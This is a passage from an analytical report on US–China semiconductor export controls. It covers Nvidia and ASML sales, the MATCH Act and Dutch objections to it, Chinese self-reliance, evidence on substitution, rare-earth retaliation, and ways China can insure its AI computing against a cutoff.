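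Nvidia's licensed sales to China were only about 2% of its data-centre revenue in its latest quarter. Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that the US government sets policy and Nvidia's responsibility is to comply. He didn't ask for permission to sell more to China. That fits a company with little left to lose there, but Huang was also answering questions about smuggling and his own conduct. The scandal at Nvidia and Huang's testimony had nothing to do with the quality of Chinese chips, yet Stan (2026) reports in *Dutch minister heads to Washington as MATCH Act joins US defence bill* that both increased support for all three export-control bills.

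So far, China's chip industry has done more to make Beijing refuse imported chips than to make Washington cut them off. Because Huawei offers an alternative, Beijing can turn away Nvidia's chips, and it has done so with both the H20 and the H200.

### The case for selling chips and the case for denying machines

Nvidia argues that American chips keep their buyers tied to American technology. The first principle in Huang's Senate statement was that the United States is best served when "the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". He had applied this to China more directly in May 2025, when he called the export controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the country's AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50%. On this view, Chinese developers who use CUDA aren't finding and fixing the faults in Huawei's software, and Washington can still threaten a cutoff later.

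DeepSeek's return to Nvidia after its failed training run on Ascends supports the first part of this argument, that developers who can get Nvidia chips usually prefer them. But Nvidia's argument also requires Beijing to let companies buy the chips, and Beijing has often refused. Huawei also can't make enough chips to meet demand. As long as it sells everything it makes, an extra H200 in China takes no revenue away from it. Sales of Nvidia chips could slow the growth of Huawei's software, but they would do little to slow its chip production.

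Supporters of tighter rules expect Beijing to replace imports no matter what foreigners sell it. They point to a policy that dates from at least 2015 and to the recent rule that factories adding capacity must buy half their equipment from domestic suppliers. If China will stop buying foreign machines as soon as it can, selling it more only helps it reach that point. Invezz's *ASML stock tumbles as US bill threatens China chip tool sales* (2026) quotes the office of Representative Michael Baumgartner, the MATCH Act's lead sponsor in the House, as saying that American controls were meant "to slow China's semiconductor indigenization" and that allies had left gaps that China was exploiting.

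Some of the senators who questioned Huang made a simpler argument, which doesn't depend on any forecast of Chinese industry. According to the transcript published by Hendrix, Senator Scott said that if advanced chips are going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Senator Warren objected to letting the Chinese military use American AI technology against the United States. China can use the chips it buys now for military work even if it always depends on Nvidia.

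A chipmaking machine can add far more computing than chips of the same price. That is a reason to restrict ASML's machines even while Nvidia may sell advanced chips, a policy that critics see as contradictory, IO+ reports. At the yields assumed earlier, one immersion machine handling 1,000 advanced wafers a month could print the dies for about 245,000 Ascend 950s a year, equal to about 125,000 H100s. The machine costs about €65 million (roughly $75 million), which would buy about 2,800 H200s at $27,000 each.

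This comparison overstates how much machines matter now, because it attributes a whole factory's output to one machine and because China already has far more immersion machines than it needs to make its AI processors. An additional machine matters more at CXMT, where new production lines would ease the actual shortage, which is in memory. It will also matter more once older machines start to fail.

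CSIS replies that the United States should sell more critical technology to China because China wants to replace it. The countries that supply Western equipment have leverage as long as Chinese factories need it, and each new restriction shortens that period. For machines, the leverage comes mostly from servicing. A machine can print wafers for well over a decade after its sale, so refusing to sell more machines doesn't threaten a factory that already has one, but refusing to supply spare parts might. More sales would therefore give the Netherlands, where ASML is based, more factories to threaten, but they would also give China more machines to keep running if the threat failed.

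### The Dutch and European objections

The Dutch government doesn't oppose export controls in general. *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen* (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026), a written exchange between a member of parliament and the trade minister, records that the Netherlands shares its partners' security concerns about advanced chip technology. Sjoerdsma, the minister, called the Dutch approach "surgical" and said the government judges each licence application on its merits. European law also requires the rules to be neutral between countries. The MATCH Act, by contrast, names China and tells allies to restrict exports to it.

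In *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma* (Sjoerdsma, 2026), his answers to a second set of questions in June, the minister objected mainly to the bill's reach beyond American borders. He also warned that broad restrictions could weaken the market position of Dutch companies. He was blunter by November. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that he told parliament the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all.

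Others objected over the following week. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the act "extremely unwise" and that the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, expressed serious concerns. The Dutch parliament also warned Congress in a letter that the United States could undermine the technological advantage it wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Beijing has an interest in publicising a quarrel between allies, but the Dutch politicians did make these statements.

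ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, made the backfire argument most directly in October, when he said the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing machines. In the earlier example, if a ban shortened China's wait for its own machines from eight years to six, it would deny China 300 units of computing instead of 400. The ban would still hurt China a great deal, but China would become independent two years sooner, and after that no foreign government could threaten it with this kind of ban.

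Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on when AI computing matters most. By the earlier estimates, a ban on new machines could halve Huawei's output in 2028, while faster progress in Chinese lithography would help China mostly in the 2030s. There is therefore little reason to worry about a ban speeding up that progress if AI will be decisive within two or three years, but good reason if the contest will be slower.

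Supporters of the act can also point out that the Dutch approach has not been very restrictive. If the estimates in the servicing section are right, about 70% of the immersion machines ASML shipped in 2024 and 2025 went to China, while the Netherlands was reviewing sales of the better ones case by case.

### Beijing's view of self-reliance

In April 2018, the United States barred its companies from selling parts to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telephone equipment, and ZTE stopped most of its operations within weeks. In May, Xi Jinping told Chinese scientists that the country could not get core technologies by buying or begging for them. The five-year plan for 2021–25 then made scientific and technological self-reliance a strategic support for national development. On this view, a domestic chip is worth making even if it doesn't match Nvidia's, because the US government can't order its maker to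 stop selling it.

The weakness in this position is dependence on foreign suppliers upstream, which is why Beijing now emphasizes domestic equipment so heavily. But CSIS reports that Beijing gave Samsung and SK Hynix one-year waivers from the 50% rule to let them import lithography machines for their factories in China.

### Whether export controls sped up Chinese substitution

The backfire argument depends on the claim that the controls made Chinese companies replace foreign technology faster, which is hard to test.

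Jin and colleagues made one of the more careful attempts to measure a Chinese response, although they studied software, not chips. They counted forks of projects related to language models on GitHub, where programmers share code. A fork is a personal copy of a project that a programmer makes to work on. The counts covered the weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022 and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. They compared the change among Chinese developers with the change among American ones, and with forks of unrelated projects.

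Forks rose by 0.143 per project per week in the Chinese group and by 0.012 in the American group. The difference, 0.131, was largest around the controls that directly restricted advanced chips. This is consistent with Chinese developers turning to open models that no foreign government could take away.

The study has some weak points. Jin and colleagues didn't know where the developers were, so they assigned every fork made up to hour 17 of the day to China and later ones to the United States. If those hours are in universal time, as GitHub's records usually are, the Chinese group also includes forks made during Europe's working day and the morning on the American east coast. DeepSeek released its V3 model a few weeks after the controls of December 2024, and the model would have attracted Chinese developers even without the controls. The CHIPS Act mainly subsidised American factories, so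 a response to it wouldn't show the effect of a restriction.

Jin and colleagues claim that controls spurred substitution in technology more broadly, citing a 2024 article by Han, Jiang and Mei, *Mapping US–China technology decoupling*. That article is based largely on patents, and an early version circulated in 2021, so it is of limited use for judging the chip controls that began in October 2022.

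People in the industry are more confident. American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) describes the 2022 controls as "rocket fuel" for Chinese toolmakers and predicts that by 2028 every new Chinese factory will be able to run with half its tools made in China, even without state support. The article also says that Chinese chipmakers considered switching to domestic tools undesirable and impractical before 2022, contrary to the common view that China always pursued self-reliance aggressively. One industry insider called the change since 2022 the largest unforced technology transfer in history.

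This account fits the long history of Chinese chip plans. The government set up its first national chip fund in 2014, but its plans depended on chipmakers who preferred foreign machines. The controls probably changed buyers' behaviour more than the government's aims. YMTC, which has worked without American tools or servicing since 2022, had to try Chinese machines that it would otherwise have rejected.

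But several other changes at about the same time could also explain why the Chinese-made share of new equipment rose from 25% to 35% in a year. Besides the latest round of the national chip fund, there is a new state venture fund meant to raise up to $144 billion. The AI boom increased demand for chips of every kind, and Beijing began requiring factories to buy Chinese tools. The rise therefore doesn't show what would have happened without the controls. Comparing it with the earlier drive for self-reliance doesn't isolate their effect either, since some of that drive was a reaction to the cutoffs of ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2020.

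A better test would compare companies that the controls reached at different times. YMTC lost American tools in late 2022 and CXMT in January 2025. If the controls caused the switch, YMTC's purchases of Chinese tools should have risen about two years before CXMT's. Even this comparison would be complicated, because CXMT expected the restrictions and stockpiled foreign machines. In the short run, the threat of a cutoff can increase both imports and the switch to Chinese tools.

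### Rare earths as a counter-threat

China can also discourage a cutoff by threatening one of its own. Its strongest threat is to withhold rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in strong magnets, lasers and many electronic parts. According to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), China mines most of the world's supply and refines more than 90% of it. Chipmakers need rare earths too, because the motors that move the wafer in a lithography machine contain such magnets.

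In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced broad tariffs, Beijing began requiring licences to export seven rare earth elements, including the dysprosium and terbium that keep magnets strong at high temperatures. Carmakers ran short of magnets within weeks, and Ford stopped work at a factory in Chicago in May. China agreed to approve more exports in the July truce that ended the American restrictions on design software.

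Beijing went much further in October 2025. It added five more elements to its export controls and claimed authority over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does with foreign products made with American technology. It also announced case-by-case review for exports used to make advanced chips. Washington had just extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, which would have affected thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, each side suspended its new measures for a year.

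The truce now depends on short extensions. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that on 9 November Beijing extended the suspension by two months, to 10 January 2027. The licences for the first seven elements remain in force. A separate suspension of restrictions on exporting minerals such as gallium and germanium to the United States runs until 27 January, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

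Rare earths have therefore done more than China's chip industry to get new American restrictions withdrawn. They have had much less effect on old ones. The October 2022 rules are still in place, and China still can't buy an EUV machine. The permission to sell H200s to China, which came a month after the truce, may be an exception, although Trump presented it mainly as a source of revenue.

China has similar leverage over Europe. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in the Netherlands. According to CSIS, American pressure was part of the reason. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and Honda had to shut factories in Mexico. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. China's leverage came from packaging cheap chips for cars, which it already does very well.

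Beijing has since expanded its legal powers. Regulations from April 2026 combine its export controls and anti-sanctions measures in one system. Sjoerdsma describes a separate decree under which China can punish foreign organisations for helping to carry out another country's extraterritorial laws. ASML could then face Chinese punishment if it refused to service a machine in Shanghai to avoid breaking American rules.

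The December defence bill is a hard test for this kind of deterrence. If the president signs it on 31 December, the pause on rare earths ends ten days later, and Beijing could retaliate simply by letting it lapse. Congress included the export rules anyway. A threat works best on someone who can trade away what provoked it, and a president can't withdraw an act of Congress in return for magnets, as he could a licensing letter. CSIS makes the related point that new legal mandates would leave the administration less room to negotiate.

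Like export controls, retaliation weakens with use because it pushes the target to develop other sources of supply. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, the main American rare-earth producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price. New refineries take years to build, so China's threat to withhold rare earths should remain strong for the rest of the decade. But Beijing also has to rely on the same threat in every other dispute with Washington, including those over tariffs and Taiwan.

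### The computing China gives up by avoiding Nvidia

When Beijing steers companies away from Nvidia, China gives up computing in normal times in return for protection later. The H200s in Hong Kong give an idea of how much. If there are 600,000 and each counts as one H100, keeping them out deprives China of computing equal to 68% of what Huawei will make in 2026. If Beijing eventually approved 200,000, the loss would fall to 400,000 chips. If the count is too high, as Nvidia's accounts suggest, the loss would be smaller still.

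Buying Huawei chips instead wouldn't replace this computing. 600,000 H200s cost about $16 billion, which would buy about 440,000 Ascend 950DTs at their recent price, with the computing power of about 220,000 H100s. But Huawei will make only about 320,000 Ascend 950DTs this year, and other customers want all of them, so for now a company that gives up an H200 mostly gets nothing in its place.

The loss from the H20 was smaller. In August 2025 Nvidia told investors that it could sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the next quarter if political problems eased, but it sold almost none. At an assumed $12,000 each, the unsold chips would have equalled about 25,000 to 60,000 H100s in raw computing power, though they would have been more useful than that for inference.

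China gives up more computing power by refusing American chips now that Washington offers better ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the best restricted Nvidia chip was 23.6 times as fast as the best one China could freely buy, and that the new policy reduces this ratio to 3.54. An Ascend 950 is about half as fast as an H200, so the best restricted Nvidia chip is still about seven times as fast as what a company limited to the Ascend can use.

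Beijing does benefit when developers have to use Ascend chips, because those developers improve the software and a guaranteed market makes it easier for chipmakers to raise money. Chinese officials also distrust Nvidia's chips, and an American law requiring location checks on the chips would give them a better reason for that distrust.

Keeping out Nvidia would have to bring Huawei's growth forward by about a year to make up for the loss of 600,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei's output with Chinese memory will be 120,000 in 2026 and 1 million in 2028, which implies about 350,000 in 2027 if it grows at a steady rate. Reaching the 2028 level a year early would therefore give China about 650,000 more. But Huawei is short of memory rather than customers, so keeping out Nvidia probably wouldn't speed up its growth that much.

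### Comparing ways to insure against a cutoff

China can protect its computing with its own factories, a stockpile of chips, machines rented abroad, or the threat of retaliation. The costs below are rough. The rental cost is based on $2 an hour per H100-equivalent, and the state funds support many technologies besides AI chips.

| Insurance | Cost | Speed | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own factories | State funds of about $48 billion and up to $144 billion, plus private investment | Years for chips and memory; the 2030s for lithography | Loss of foreign machines, parts, servicing or photoresist |
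| Stockpiled chips | About $27 billion for 1 million H200s | Months, if both governments allow it | A sales ban before delivery, ageing and failures |
| Computing rented abroad | About $18 billion a year for the 1.03 million H100-equivalents China now rents | Weeks, if machines are free | An order to cloud companies |
| Retaliation | Little until China uses it, then lost exports and customers | Days to announce, weeks or months to hurt | New suppliers, foreign stockpiles or a government willing to bear the cost |

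For a cutoff in the next two or three years, stockpiled chips give the most computing for the money. For $27 billion, China could buy a million H200s, which would increase the stock inside the country by about a third and be useful immediately. The same money would buy Ascends equal to only about 370,000 H100s. But a stockpile loses value quickly. If the computing used for a frontier training run keeps growing fivefold a year, a stock large enough for one full run today will be enough for only a fifth of one next year.

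Renting costs as much as buying after about 18 months, before counting the buyer's servers, buildings and electricity. It also gives no protection against a ban on remote access, and IO+ reports that the Commerce Department has already closed one loophole for foreign data centres. Much Chinese use of such centres must have remained possible, since Senator Scott was still complaining about it in December. One advantage of rented machines over Chinese factories is that they would keep running if ASML stopped servicing its equipment in China.

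Factories are the slowest of the four, but only they can keep replacing chips for as long as a cutoff lasts. They may also make threats of retaliation more believable, since a country that can survive an escalation has less to fear from starting one. China already dominated rare earths in 2018, but when the United States cut off ZTE, China negotiated, and the company paid a $1 billion fine. In 2025, China retaliated with export controls on rare earths. One explanation is that Huawei and SMIC had by then shown that China could get by with its own chips. Another is that China passed a comprehensive export-control law only in 2020 and had since practised using it on other minerals.
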